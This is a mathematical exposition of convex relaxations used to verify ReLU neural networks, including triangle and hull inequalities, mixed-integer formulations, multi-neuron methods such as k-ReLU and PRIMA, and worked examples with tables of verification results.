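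One of their examples has a node with output $y = \max(0, -1.5p + q + 0.5)$, where $p$ lies between 0 and 3 and $q$ between 0 and 1.5. The pre-activation ranges from −4 to 2, so the budget is 2, of which $p$ can take at most 4.5 and $q$ at most 1.5. The triangle relaxation gives the point $p = 1$, $q = 1.5$, $y = 1.5$. Here $t_p = \tfrac23$ and $t_q = 1$, so the whole budget goes to $p$, and the point violates the resulting limit $y \le 2 \cdot \tfrac23 = \tfrac43$. In terms of $p$, the new inequality is $y \le 2 - \tfrac23 p$. Replacing the triangle's upper edge with it lowers the bound on the whole network's output from 4 to about 3.83. The true maximum is 3, so most of the relaxation gap remains.

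### Experiments from 2020

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this test. OptC2V solves the linear program with a triangle at every node, adds the most violated inequality for each node, and repeats this for three rounds. FastC2V starts from DeepPoly, which keeps one lower and one upper line per node, and replaces an upper line once if the current solution violates a hull inequality. It does not solve a linear program. The natural baselines are the triangle linear program without the added inequalities and DeepPoly.

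They ran these on seven classifiers, using the first 1,000 test images for each and leaving out those the network misclassified. Six of the networks classify handwritten digits and one classifies small colour photographs. The table gives the number of images each method verified. It also includes results for kPoly, a rival verifier that relaxes several nodes together, taken from the paper that introduced it. The last column counts the images for which a gradient attack found no counterexample, so no sound verifier could verify more.

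| Network | Perturbation | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle LP | OptC2V | kPoly | Attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 hidden layers of 100 | 0.026 | 160 | 279 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| Digits, 8 hidden layers of 100 | 0.026 | 182 | 269 | 223 | 384 | 369 | 820 |
| Digits, 5 hidden layers of 200 | 0.015 | 292 | 477 | 344 | 601 | 574 | 901 |
| Digits, 8 hidden layers of 200 | 0.015 | 259 | 392 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
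| Digits, small convolutional | 0.12 | 162 | 274 | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 0.3 | 652 | 691 | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| Photographs, small convolutional | 2/255 | 359 | 390 | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

On the first network, the hull inequalities more than doubled what the linear program could verify. FastC2V keeps only two lines per node, but it did better than the full triangle program on six of the seven networks. It therefore passed what Salman and colleagues had called the convex relaxation barrier, the best bound that any method restricted to triangles can give. The gains were smallest on the last two networks, the only ones trained for robustness.

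The linear programs were slow. On the network with eight layers of 200 nodes, the triangle program took an average of 2,825 seconds per image and OptC2V took 3,451, compared with 57 for FastC2V and 5.6 for DeepPoly. For the convolutional networks, the experimenters set weights and bounds below $10^{-5}$ to zero in the linear programs to avoid numerical trouble, so those results are for slightly altered networks.

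### A binary variable, and grouping the inputs

Anderson and colleagues wanted a better mixed-integer program than the big-M encoding, which uses a binary variable $a$, and they show how weak the relaxation of that encoding can be. Their example is a node with no bias and an even number $n$ of inputs, each between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ with weight 1. At the corner where the inputs alternate between $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$, the pre-activation is 0 and the hull allows only $y = 0$, but the relaxed encoding allows $y = \gamma n / 2$. The error at a single node can therefore grow without limit as the number of inputs increases.

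A textbook remedy splits $x$ into two parts, one for each case of the ReLU. Its relaxation is the exact hull, but every node needs its own copy of all its inputs. For a layer of 100 nodes that follows another layer of 100, this means 10,100 continuous variables instead of 100. Anderson and colleagues avoid the copies with one inequality for each set $I$ of inputs. In the notation above it is

$$y \le \sum_{i \in I} c_i t_i + a \Big(u - \sum_{i \in I} c_i\Big).$$

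The empty set gives $y \le ua$ and the full set gives $y \le z - l(1-a)$, which are the two upper limits of the big-M encoding. The other sets give the inequalities that encoding lacks. There are $2^n$ sets, but for given $x$ and $a$ the tightest inequality comes from the set of inputs with $t_i < a$, so a solver can find it with one comparison per input. On classifiers of handwritten digits, adding a few rounds of these inequalities cut the commercial solver Gurobi's solve time by orders of magnitude in some cases.

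A solver can also use only part of the family of inequalities. *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks* (Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues, 2021) divides a node's inputs into $N$ groups and keeps only the inequalities whose set $I$ is a union of whole groups. With one group, the only such sets are the empty set and the full set, so the result is big-M. With one group per input, the result is the convex hull. Splitting a group always makes the relaxation strictly tighter, and $N$ extra variables can replace the $2^N$ inequalities.

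The choice of groups matters as well as their number. For inputs between 0 and 1 with weights 1, 1, 100 and 100, Tsay and colleagues argue for pairing the two small weights together and the two large ones together. If a small weight shares a group with a large one, the group's bounds hardly constrain the small input. In their tests on verification and on the search for adversarial examples, the grouped formulations solved 25% more problems within an hour than big-M, and were on average 2.2 times faster on the problems solved. The full hull can perform worse than big-M despite its tighter bounds, because its larger program takes longer to solve for each of the many cases in the search.

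### Solving the relaxation in the dual

General-purpose solvers limit all of these methods to fairly small networks. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* replaces these solvers with two specialised algorithms for the relaxation that includes the inequalities for every set $I$. Both work on the dual problem, which attaches a nonnegative multiplier to each inequality. They adjust the multipliers to tighten the bound on the network's output, and they can stop at any time because any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound.

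The exponentially many inequalities are difficult to handle because each has its own multiplier. The first algorithm, Active Set, sets nearly all the multipliers to zero. It starts with those of the big-M constraints, improves them step by step, and periodically compares $t_i$ with $a$ to find the most violated inequalities and add their multipliers. Its memory use grows with the number of multipliers it adds. The second algorithm, Saddle Point, uses only a few inequalities in each step, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but it may search a restricted range of multipliers and miss the best bound. Both algorithms run in parallel on graphics processors and, according to the paper, produce better bounds than off-the-shelf solvers in a tenth of the time.

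### Other activation functions

The sorting argument works for any convex activation, not only the ReLU. *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (Carrasco and Muñoz, 2024) also covers S-shaped activations, such as the logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent, which are convex up to some point and concave after it.

Over an interval, the concave envelope of such a function is a straight line from the left end to a certain tie point, and the function itself from there on. For several inputs, Carrasco and Muñoz follow the ray from the corner with all $t_i = 0$ through a given point until it leaves the box. If the pre-activation at the point is already past the tie point, the envelope equals the function. If the pre-activation passes the tie point later, before the ray leaves the box, the envelope lies on the straight line. Otherwise the ray leaves through a face on which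 one input is fixed at its high end. Finding the envelope on that face is the same problem with one fewer input, and linear interpolation along the ray gives the value at the original point. The recursion needs at most $n$ one-dimensional envelopes.

The ReLU node with $z = x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$ is an example of the last case. The ray through $(0.8, 0.4)$ leaves the square at $(1, 0.5)$. On that side the node computes $\max(0, x_2 - 0.5)$, whose chord has height 0.25 at $x_2 = 0.5$. Interpolating gives $0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.2$, the same bound as the hull inequality $y \le \tfrac12 x_2$ gives. For convex activations, expanding the recursion always gives the sorting rule. Carrasco and Muñoz found no comparably simple closed formula for S-shaped activations, because the tie point can change from face to face.

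### Inputs that do not fill the box

The hull is exact if the node's inputs can lie anywhere in the box, as they usually can in the first hidden layer. The inputs to a later layer are outputs of earlier nodes that all depend on the same $x$, and many combinations never occur. Suppose two stable nodes both output the network's single input $s$, between 0 and 1, and the next node computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ from their outputs $x_1$ and $x_2$. Since $x_1 = x_2$, this node always outputs 0. Its hull over the unit square still includes $y = \tfrac12$ at the centre, which is the average of the outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, although neither of those inputs can occur.

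Tighter bounds on the pre-activation recover some of this loss. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by at most 0.1, a triangle built on the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 permits at most 0.05 at the centre, a tenth of what the hull over the square permits. The hull inequalities alone can therefore give a looser result than a triangle built on such bounds, as *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* points out, so its algorithms impose both. Tsay and colleagues compute bounds for each group of inputs by linear programming, which accounts for dependencies among the inputs within a group.

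Anderson and colleagues' theory also covers non-box input sets described by linear inequalities, but finding a violated inequality then requires solving further optimisation problems over the input set. They caution that even when every node has an ideal formulation, the combined formulation for the network may not be ideal.

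## Why exactly relaxed nodes give an over-approximated layer

The exact convex hulls of a layer's nodes do not combine into the exact convex hull of the layer. The smallest example has two nodes and one input, and it can occur even in the first hidden layer, where the inputs fill their box and interval arithmetic gives exact bounds on every pre-activation. Each node's hull is already the smallest convex set containing its graph, so only a constraint that involves both outputs can remove the error.

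### Intersecting the hulls

Suppose that a layer has $m$ nodes and that its input $x$ ranges over a convex set $D$. Let $G_i$ be the set of points $(x, y_1, \dots, y_m)$, with $x$ in $D$, in which $y_i$ is the true output of node $i$ and the other outputs can be anything. The layer's graph is the set of points that lie in every $G_i$, and the joint layer hull is the convex hull of that intersection. A node-wise relaxation gives each node its own convex set and has no constraint that ties several outputs together. The tightest relaxation of this kind takes the hull of each $G_i$ first and intersects afterwards. The order matters, because

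$$\operatorname{conv}(G_1 \cap \dots \cap G_m) \;\subseteq\; \operatorname{conv} G_1 \cap \dots \cap \operatorname{conv} G_m .$$

The right-hand side is convex and contains the layer's graph, so it contains the smallest convex set that does. The reverse inclusion can fail. For example, the sets $\{0, 2\}$ and $\{1\}$ on the number line have no point in common, so the hull of their intersection is empty, but their hulls both contain 1.

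A point $(x, y)$ lies in $\operatorname{conv} G_i$ if $x$ is a weighted average of inputs in $D$ and the outputs of node $i$ at those inputs, averaged with the same weights, give $y_i$. The inputs and weights may differ from node to node. The point lies in the joint layer hull only if a single choice of inputs and weights gives the correct average $y_i$ for every node $i$.

### Two copies of one node

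Let both nodes compute $\max(0, x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1, and let the objective be the network's output, $y_1 - y_2$, which is 0 for every input. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) uses this network as a toy example.

The triangle relaxation of each node requires

$$y_i \ge 0, \qquad y_i \ge x, \qquad y_i \le \tfrac12 (x + 1).$$

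At $x = 0$, each output can independently take any value between 0 and ½. The relaxed set therefore contains the point $x = 0$, $y_1 = \tfrac12$, $y_2 = 0$, where the objective is ½. This is the maximum, because the height of the triangle at $x$ is $(1 - |x|)/2$, which is greatest at 0. Swapping the two outputs gives the minimum, −½. The relaxation therefore gives bounds of −½ and ½ for a function that is always 0.

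Each coordinate of the spurious point is valid on its own. The value $y_1 = \tfrac12$ is the average of the outputs at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, and $y_2 = 0$ is the output at $x = 0$. However, averaging the inputs to $0$ and the $y_1$ outputs to $\tfrac12$ requires giving the two ends equal weight, which makes $y_2$ equal to $\tfrac12$ as well.

The joint layer hull is a flat triangle in the coordinates $(x, y_1, y_2)$, with corners $(-1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 1)$. It lies in the plane $y_1 = y_2$, so it gives the exact answer, 0. The node-wise set is a solid of volume 1/6 with the same three corners and two spurious ones, $(0, \tfrac12, 0)$ and $(0, 0, \tfrac12)$, which give the false bounds.

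The loss also occurs when the nodes are not identical, so a verifier cannot always avoid it by merging duplicates. If the second node computes $\max(0, x - \tfrac12)$ instead, the true range of $y_1 - y_2$ is from 0 to ½, while the two triangles allow values from −¼ to ¾.

The loss depends on the objective. For the sum $y_1 + y_2$ of the two copies, the triangles give the correct range, from 0 to 2. At the maximum, both outputs are at the top of their triangles, where both nodes average the same two inputs with the same weights.

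### A theorem that seems to say the opposite

Salman and colleagues prove in their Proposition B.3 that, for common activation functions, relaxing each node separately gives the convex hull of the whole layer if the layer is non-interactive. A layer is non-interactive if no two of its outputs depend on the same entry of its input. They take the input to be the vector of pre-activations, so a ReLU layer is non-interactive because each $y_i$ depends only on $z_i$. Max pooling, which outputs the largest value in each of several windows, is non-interactive if the windows do not overlap. A layer that computes both $\max(z_1, z_2)$ and $\max(z_2, z_3)$ is interactive because both outputs depend on $z_2$.

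The proposition assumes that the pre-activations range over a box. Any point $(z_1, y_1)$ on the graph of one node can then occur together with any point $(z_2, y_2)$ on the graph of another, so the layer's graph is the product of the nodes' graphs. The convex hull of a product is the product of the convex hulls. To see this, take a point from each node's hull and write

$$(z_1, y_1) = \sum_j \lambda_j\, p_j, \qquad (z_2, y_2) = \sum_k \mu_k\, q_k,$$

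where the $p_j$ lie on the first node's graph and the $q_k$ on the second's. If we give the pair $(p_j, q_k)$ the weight $\lambda_j \mu_k$, the weights add up to 1 and reproduce both averages. One choice of weights now serves both nodes, which is what the joint hull requires. The step works only if every pair $(p_j, q_k)$ is on the layer's graph.

For the copied nodes, some of these pairs never occur. Both pre-activations equal $x$, so they lie on the diagonal of the square $[-1, 1]^2$. The spurious point has $z = (0, 0)$ and $y = (\tfrac12, 0)$. It is the midpoint of two points on the graph of the ReLU layer over the square:

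$$z = (-1, 0),\; y = (0, 0) \qquad\text{and}\qquad z = (1, 0),\; y = (1, 0).$$

The proposition therefore correctly includes it in the hull over the square. But neither $(-1, 0)$ nor $(1, 0)$ is on the diagonal, so no input to the network produces either point.

The relaxed problem contains the equations $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = x$, but they cannot exclude the spurious point, because its pre-activations $(0, 0)$ satisfy both with $x = 0$. To exclude it, the equations would have to restrict the points that we average, before we take the convex hull.

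The two claims are consistent because they apply to different domains. The problem appears when we apply the same definition to the map from $x$ to the outputs, which is interactive because both copies depend on the single entry $x$. Salman and colleagues list the box domain as a source of looseness because it can lose correlations between a layer's pre-activations. They also stress that their relaxation is optimal for each individual ReLU constraint but may not be optimal for the network.

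The pre-activations of a first layer fill their box only if no two nodes share an input. Suppose that $x_k$ feeds two nodes with positive weights. The first node's pre-activation reaches its maximum only when $x_k$ is at the upper end of its interval, and the second's reaches its minimum only when $x_k$ is at the lower end. Both cannot happen at once, so the pre-activations never reach the corner of the box that combines them. With other signs, they miss other corners. In a fully connected layer with nonzero weights, every pair of nodes shares all its inputs, so the box always contains combinations that never occur.

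### When the node-wise bound is still exact

A spurious point does harm only if the objective favours it. Consider a network with one hidden layer, and suppose that we minimise $p \cdot x + \sum_i c_i y_i$. Once $x$ is fixed, a node-wise relaxation lets us choose each output independently. A node with positive $c_i$ takes its lowest permitted output, which is the true value $\max(0, z_i)$. A node with negative $c_i$ takes its upper limit at $x$, which we call $H_i(x)$. The relaxed minimum is therefore

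$$\min_{x \in X} \Big[\, p \cdot x + \sum_{c_i > 0} c_i \max(0, z_i) \;-\; \sum_{c_i < 0} |c_i|\, H_i(x) \Big].$$

All the error in a minimum comes from nodes with negative weights in the objective, and all the error in a maximum comes from nodes with positive weights. The copied nodes have one weight of each sign, so their lower and upper bounds both contain error.

In the simplest exact case, the computed bounds show that every node is stable. Each node's constraint is then $y = z$ or $y = 0$, so all the constraints are linear and the relaxed set equals the true set at any depth. Mao and colleagues use this fact as the stopping rule for a search that splits unstable nodes. The search can close a case once the bounds show that no unstable nodes remain.

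Another exact case is a single hidden layer whose nodes take disjoint sets of inputs from a box. No two pre-activations share an input, so together they can take every combination of values in their box, and Proposition B.3 applies. Triangles then give the true optimum for every linear function of the layer's pre-activations and outputs. If the objective also depends on individual inputs, we need the vector-input node hull for each node. The product argument also works for these hulls, with $x$ in place of $z$.

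Relaxing the nodes does not change the minimum, even in a deep network with shared inputs, if all the weights after the first layer are nonnegative, including those in the objective. To see why, we can compare any relaxed point with the real network at the same input $x$. The first layer has the same pre-activations in both, and the relaxation requires $y \ge \max(0, z)$, so the relaxed outputs are at least the real ones. Because the weights are nonnegative, the next layer's relaxed pre-activations are also at least the real ones. The ReLU is nondecreasing, so the same holds for that layer's outputs, and so on up to the objective. No relaxed point therefore has a lower objective than the real network has at the same $x$, so the relaxed minimum equals the true one.

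The proof holds for any signs of the biases and the first layer's weights. It doesn't use the upper edges of the triangles, so the minimum is exact as long as the pre-activation bounds are valid, even if they are loose. The condition rarely holds in robustness verification, because the weights of a margin usually have mixed signs.

### Maxima and conflicting inputs

Maximising with nonnegative weights is harder because every unstable node contributes its upper limit. The vector-input node hull still gives the exact maximum for one hidden layer over a box if each input's nonzero weights into the hidden nodes all have the same sign.

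A single node's upper limit comes from averaging over a chain of corners, which moves the inputs one by one from the ends that lower the pre-activation to the ends that raise it. If these ends are the same for every node, all the nodes share the same chain and the same averaging weights. A single average then puts every output at its upper limit, so that point belongs to the joint layer hull. This still holds if some nodes have all their signs reversed, because they go through the same corners in the opposite order.

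This explains the result for a network that we have already bounded with intervals. It has four inputs between −1 and 1, pre-activations

$$z_1 = \tfrac12 x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = -\tfrac12 x_1 + x_3, \quad z_3 = x_4, \quad z_4 = x_2 + 2,$$

and output $y_1 + 2y_2 - y_3 + y_4$, with a true maximum of 6.5. Interval arithmetic gives 7.5. The triangles' upper edges are $y_1 \le \tfrac12(z_1 + 1.5)$ and $y_2 \le \tfrac12(z_2 + 1.5)$, and they lower the bound to 7. With the vector-input node hulls, the limits at $x_2 = x_3 = 1$ are

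$$y_1 \le 1 + \tfrac12 x_1, \qquad y_2 \le 1 - \tfrac12 x_1,$$

so $y_1 + 2y_2 \le 3 - \tfrac12 x_1$. This is at most 3.5, and adding $y_4 = 3$ gives 6.5, the exact answer. Nodes 1 and 2 disagree about the sign of $x_1$, but we can treat node 2 as a node with all its signs reversed, because no other node reads $x_3$. Node 3 has a negative weight in the output, which does no harm because it shares no input with the others.

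The signs conflict, for example, in the network that encodes MaxCut. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, and it sums the nodes $\max(0, x_i - x_j)$ and $\max(0, x_j - x_i)$ over all edges. Its maximum is the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the points are split in two. For three points all joined to one another, the true maximum is 2, because two of the points must be in the same group.

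The vector-input node hull limits the first node of an edge to at most $x_i$ and at most $1 - x_j$, and the second to at most $x_j$ and at most $1 - x_i$. If every input is ½, all six nodes can output ½, and the relaxed output is 3. For each edge separately, these node outputs are the equal-weight average of the true outputs at two inputs, one with $x_i = 1$ and $x_j = 0$ and one with the two values exchanged. A single average for all three edges would have to use inputs at which every two of the three values differ by 1, which is impossible for three numbers between 0 and 1.

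The triangle relaxation also gives 3, so the larger hull description does not improve the bound here. When all $n$ points are joined to each other, both relaxations give $n(n-1)/2$, the total number of edges, while the true maximum is $n^2/4$, rounded down. For 100 points, the relaxations give 4,950 and the true maximum is 2,500. Both relaxations give the exact minimum of the same network, because all the output weights are positive.

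The joint layer hull gives the true maximum for all these graphs, because the output is linear in the values of the single hidden layer. Optimising over that hull is therefore as hard as MaxCut, and practical algorithms approximate it by relaxing small groups of nodes together.

### Four uses of similar names

The terms for these relaxations differ from paper to paper, and some claims look contradictory until we translate them.

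Salman and colleagues call a relaxation layer-wise if it relaxes each layer's constraint $y = \sigma(z)$ separately over a box of pre-activations, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. By their Proposition B.3, the best such relaxation for a ReLU network is a triangle at every node. Their "optimal layer-wise" relaxation is therefore node-wise in the sense used here.

Mao and colleagues also call a relaxation layerwise if none of its constraints spans more than one layer, but they do not replace the domain with a box. Their strongest version computes the joint layer hull, which is the convex hull of the layer's whole graph over the convex polytope of its inputs. They count the affine map and the ReLU as separate layers, so the domain of the ReLU step is a polytope of pre-activations. For the two copied nodes, this polytope is the diagonal segment, and the relaxation gives 0. The method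 is never looser than triangles built on the same bounds, and it can be strictly tighter. Its remaining error comes from replacing a nonconvex set of outputs with a convex domain for the next layer.

*ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* uses "layer relaxation" in a different sense. It computes bounds for one node at a time, and its layer relaxation leaves out the constraints of other layers, or of other nodes in the same layer. It calls letting the binary variable take fractional values "ReLU relaxation". Dropping the later layers does not loosen the bounds when the network's outputs are unrestricted, because those layers then place no limit on the values before them.

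In the paper's experiment on ten randomly initialised networks with hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 nodes, interval arithmetic, which uses both kinds of relaxation, gave an average distance of 3.66 between lower and upper bounds. A linear program that relaxes the ReLUs but keeps all the layers gave 1.94. An exact treatment of the ReLUs that drops the later layers gave 1.26, the same as the procedure that relaxes nothing. The experiment also placed limits on the outputs, but they were too wide to affect this comparison.

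The labels "single-neuron" and "multi-neuron" are similarly ambiguous. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues call the vector-input node hull a single-neuron relaxation because it describes the output of one node. For Mao and colleagues, a single-neuron constraint involves only one pre-activation and the matching output. They call a relaxation multi-neuron if it uses several pre-activations, even if it constrains only one output. Their family $\mathcal{M}_k$ takes the hull of up to $k$ outputs and all the layer's pre-activations, and $\mathcal{M}_1$ is closely related to the vector-input node hull.

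They test $\mathcal{M}_1$ on the larger of two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, written as $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. A stable node carries $x_2$ through the hidden layer, so the layer's pre-activations are $a = x_1 - x_2$ and $b = x_2$. For the unstable node's output $y$, $\mathcal{M}_1$ gives the limits $y \le a + b$ and $y \le 1 - b$. These equal $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$, the limits from the vector-input node hull, so the bound is again exact.

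An earlier multi-neuron method, k-ReLU, groups only unstable nodes and uses only their pre-activations. This network has one unstable node, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and gives a bound of 1.5 for any $k$. In the theorem that no single-neuron relaxation can bound this maximum exactly, "single-neuron" means the triangle relaxation. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the exact bound from the hull, which Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also call single-neuron.

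Repeating the construction extends the result to the maximum of $d$ numbers. The first maximum, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, varies independently of $x_3$, so the pair again fills a square. The bound remains exact at each step because the two values have no correlation that the relaxation could lose.

### The order of tightness

If all the relaxations use the same input box and the bounds that interval arithmetic derives from it, their feasible sets are nested. The joint layer hull lies inside the intersection of the vector-input node hulls, which lies inside the set the triangles allow, which lies inside the box from interval arithmetic. This nesting can fail if the triangles use tighter pre-activation bounds.

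The next table gives the upper bounds for four networks with one hidden layer. Triangles give tighter bounds than intervals on all four. Each of the two further steps tightens the bound on two of the networks and leaves it unchanged on the other two.

| Objective to maximise | True value | Joint layer hull | Vector-input node hulls | Triangles | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of two copied nodes | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
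| Larger of two numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Network with four inputs | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| MaxCut on three joined points | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The copied nodes have only one input, so the vector-input node hull is the triangle itself. In the second and third networks, the triangles lose information within a single node, and the vector-input hull restores it. In the MaxCut network, the only information lost is about how the nodes relate to each other.

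Whether a relaxation is exact therefore depends on which graph we take the hull of, over which domain, and which variables the objective uses:

| Relaxation | Graph whose hull we take | Domain | Linear objectives for which it is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | One ReLU: its pre-activation and output | An interval of the pre-activation | Functions of that pre-activation and output, if the interval is the true range |
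| A triangle at every node of a layer | The ReLU layer: all its pre-activations and outputs | A box of pre-activations | Functions of all the pre-activations and outputs, if the pre-activations fill the box |
| Vector-input node hull | One node: all its inputs and its output | A box of inputs | Functions of the inputs and that output, if the inputs fill the box |
| Joint layer hull | The layer: all its inputs and outputs | The set of inputs that reaches the layer | Functions of the layer's inputs and all its outputs |
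| Hull of the whole network | The network: its inputs and final outputs | The network's input set | Functions of the network's inputs and outputs |

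## Relaxing several nodes together

Practical methods couple a layer's nodes only partially, because optimising over the joint layer hull is as hard as MaxCut. Some compute a joint hull for a few nodes at a time, and others add constraints on products of the nodes' values. Both take far more computation than relaxing each node separately with a triangle.

### Two nodes that share their inputs

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and consider two nodes with pre-activations

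$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

The task is to maximise $y_1 + y_2$. These nodes form the first layer of an example in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019).

Each pre-activation ranges from −2 to 2, so the upper edges of the triangles are $y_i \le 1 + \tfrac12 z_i$. Adding them gives

$$y_1 + y_2 \le 2 + \tfrac12(z_1 + z_2) = 2 + x_1 \le 3.$$

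The relaxation attains 3 at the input $(1, 0)$ with both outputs at 1.5, although the real outputs there are both 1.

The triangles ignore the fact that $z_1$ and $z_2$ cannot both be large. Since $z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1$ and $z_1 - z_2 = 2x_2$, both the sum and the difference lie between −2 and 2, which means that $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$. The pre-activations fill a diamond with half the area of the square that the triangles assume. We can turn this into a limit on the outputs with the identity $2\max(0,z) - z = |z|$:

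$$2y_1 + 2y_2 - z_1 - z_2 = |z_1| + |z_2| \le 2.$$

The left-hand side is linear, so the inequality holds on the whole joint hull. It gives $y_1 + y_2 \le 1 + x_1 \le 2$, and 2 is the true maximum.

This inequality and the lower edges of the two triangles describe the joint hull completely. The hull's five corners are the points of the graph above the centre and the four tips of the diamond. We can write a point $(z_1, z_2, y_1, y_2)$ as a weighted average of these corners by giving the tips the weights $y_1/2$, $(y_1 - z_1)/2$, $y_2/2$ and $(y_2 - z_2)/2$, and the centre the remainder. The lower edges make the four tip weights nonnegative, and the new inequality makes the remainder nonnegative.

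The vector-input node hulls also give the exact answer here, because they include the limits $y_1 \le 1 + x_2$ and $y_2 \le 1 - x_2$, which add up to $y_1 + y_2 \le 2$. But they do not include the joint inequality, so they are not exact for every objective. For example, $y_1 + y_2 - x_1$ equals $\tfrac12(|z_1| + |z_2|)$ and has a true maximum of 1. The joint hull gives this value, but the node hulls give 2, the same as the triangles, because they allow both outputs to be 1 at the input $(0,0)$.

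### The k-ReLU procedure

Singh and colleagues' method, k-ReLU, computes such hulls automatically for groups of $k$ nodes:

1. Run a cheap verifier to find the range of every pre-activation, and put the unstable nodes into groups of $k$. Nodes with large triangles go together.
2. For each group, use the same verifier to bound every sum $a_1 z_1 + \dots + a_k z_k$ with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. Leaving out the case where all the coefficients are zero, this gives $3^k - 1$ inequalities, which define a polytope of pre-activations.
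3. Cut the polytope into up to $2^k$ pieces, one for each pattern of signs.
4. Within a piece every ReLU is linear, so add the equation $y_i = z_i$ or $y_i = 0$ for each node.
5. Take the convex hull of all the pieces together, and add its inequalities to a linear program for the network.

For the two nodes above, step 2 produces the diamond, and step 5 produces the five inequalities of the joint hull.

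All the improvement comes from the sums in step 2. Salman and colleagues' proposition shows that if the polytope were the full box of pre-activations, the hull would be the product of the triangles. Singh and colleagues prove that the relaxation is strictly tighter than the triangles if some group's polytope excludes part of its box.

The polytope can still be too large to help with a particular objective. It is exact for two copies of one node, because the bounds on $z_1 - z_2$ force the pre-activations to be equal. But suppose the nodes compute $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, 2x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The true value of $2y_1 - y_2$ is always 0. The polytope contains the pre-activation pairs $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, which never occur, and their average allows $y_1 = \tfrac12$ and $y_2 = 0$ at $x = 0$. The bound is therefore 1, the same as the triangles give. A bound on $2z_1 - z_2$ would fix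 this, but k-ReLU does not use the coefficient 2.

### Which nodes to group

The MaxCut network for three joined points shows how much the bound depends on which nodes are relaxed together. Its six nodes compute $\max(0, x_i - x_j)$, one for each ordered pair of inputs. The true maximum is 2, but relaxing each node separately with a triangle gives an upper bound of 3.

Relaxing the nodes in pairs leaves the bound at 3, even when all 15 pairs are used together. The triangle relaxation reaches 3 when every input and every output is ½. For any two of the six nodes, this point is the average of two points that the exact nodes produce at inputs made of zeros and ones, so it lies in the convex hull of every pair.

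Groups of three can give the exact answer. Suppose one group contains the nodes with pre-activations $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_3$ and $x_3 - x_1$, which add up to 0. If only one is positive, it is at most 1. If two are positive, their sum equals the absolute value of the negative one, which is also at most 1. The three outputs therefore add up to at most 1. The same holds for the other three nodes, so the bound is 2. If we instead group $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_1$ and $x_2 - x_3$, and put the remaining nodes in the other group, the bound is 3 again. Triangle size cannot be used to choose between these groupings, because all six triangles are the same size.

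The choice of which nodes to group may matter less in practice. When Singh and colleagues grouped nodes at random in a small convolutional network, the number of images they verified fell from 35 to 34 out of 100.

### Approximating the hull of a larger group

A polytope can be described by a list of its corners or a list of its inequalities. If we have the corners of several polytopes, we can describe their convex hull by combining the lists. But a linear program needs the inequalities, and converting one description into the other can take a very long time. A cube in $d$ dimensions has only $2d$ inequalities but $2^d$ corners, while other shapes have more inequalities than corners.

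The hull for a group of $k$ nodes lies in $2k$ dimensions. The polytope of pre-activations has 26 inequalities and up to eight pieces for $k = 3$, and 242 inequalities and up to 32 pieces for $k = 5$. A whole layer of 100 nodes could have $2^{100}$ pieces, and it contains 161,700 possible groups of three. For $k = 5$, Singh and colleagues therefore compute the hull of each of the ten groups of three within the five nodes and intersect the results, rather than computing the exact hull.

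PRIMA, a verifier by Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), replaces the exact hull with a faster approximation. It uses overlapping groups of three to five nodes. To limit the number of groups, it divides the layer into sets of nodes, chooses groups within each set, and restricts how many nodes any two groups share. For each group, it starts from the same $3^k - 1$ bounds as k-ReLU and splits the polytope by the sign of one node's input at a time. It then merges the pieces step by step, which replaces one large hull problem with several in fewer dimensions. The merging algorithm keeps partial lists of both corners and inequalities. It runs in polynomial time and is exact in low dimensions. In higher dimensions it may return a set larger than the hull, which is still sound. Müller and colleagues report that this approach lets PRIMA process up to 100 times more groups.

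WraLU, from *ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024), avoids most of the conversion by using the shape of the ReLU. It adds one output at a time. For the two nodes on the diamond, the graph of $y_1$ consists of two flat pieces, $y_1 = 0$ where $z_1 \le 0$ and $y_1 = z_1$ where $z_1 \ge 0$. Both are lower faces of the hull because the ReLU is convex. Each outer edge of these pieces borders one face that is still missing. WraLU pairs the edge with a corner elsewhere on the graph and keeps the plane through them if the whole graph lies on one side of it. In the coordinates $(z_1, z_2, y_1)$, the edge from $(-2, 0, 0)$ to $(0, 2, 0)$ and the corner $(2, 0, 2)$ give

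$$2y_1 \le 2 + z_1 - z_2.$$

The mirror image of this edge gives $2y_1 \le 2 + z_1 + z_2$. The resulting polytope is the input set for the second ReLU, and repeating the construction gives the joint inequality $2y_1 + 2y_2 - z_1 - z_2 \le 2$. The final set is exact in this example, but in general it can be larger than the hull, partly because each round after the first starts from a set that may contain spurious points.

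### What joint hulls achieve in experiments

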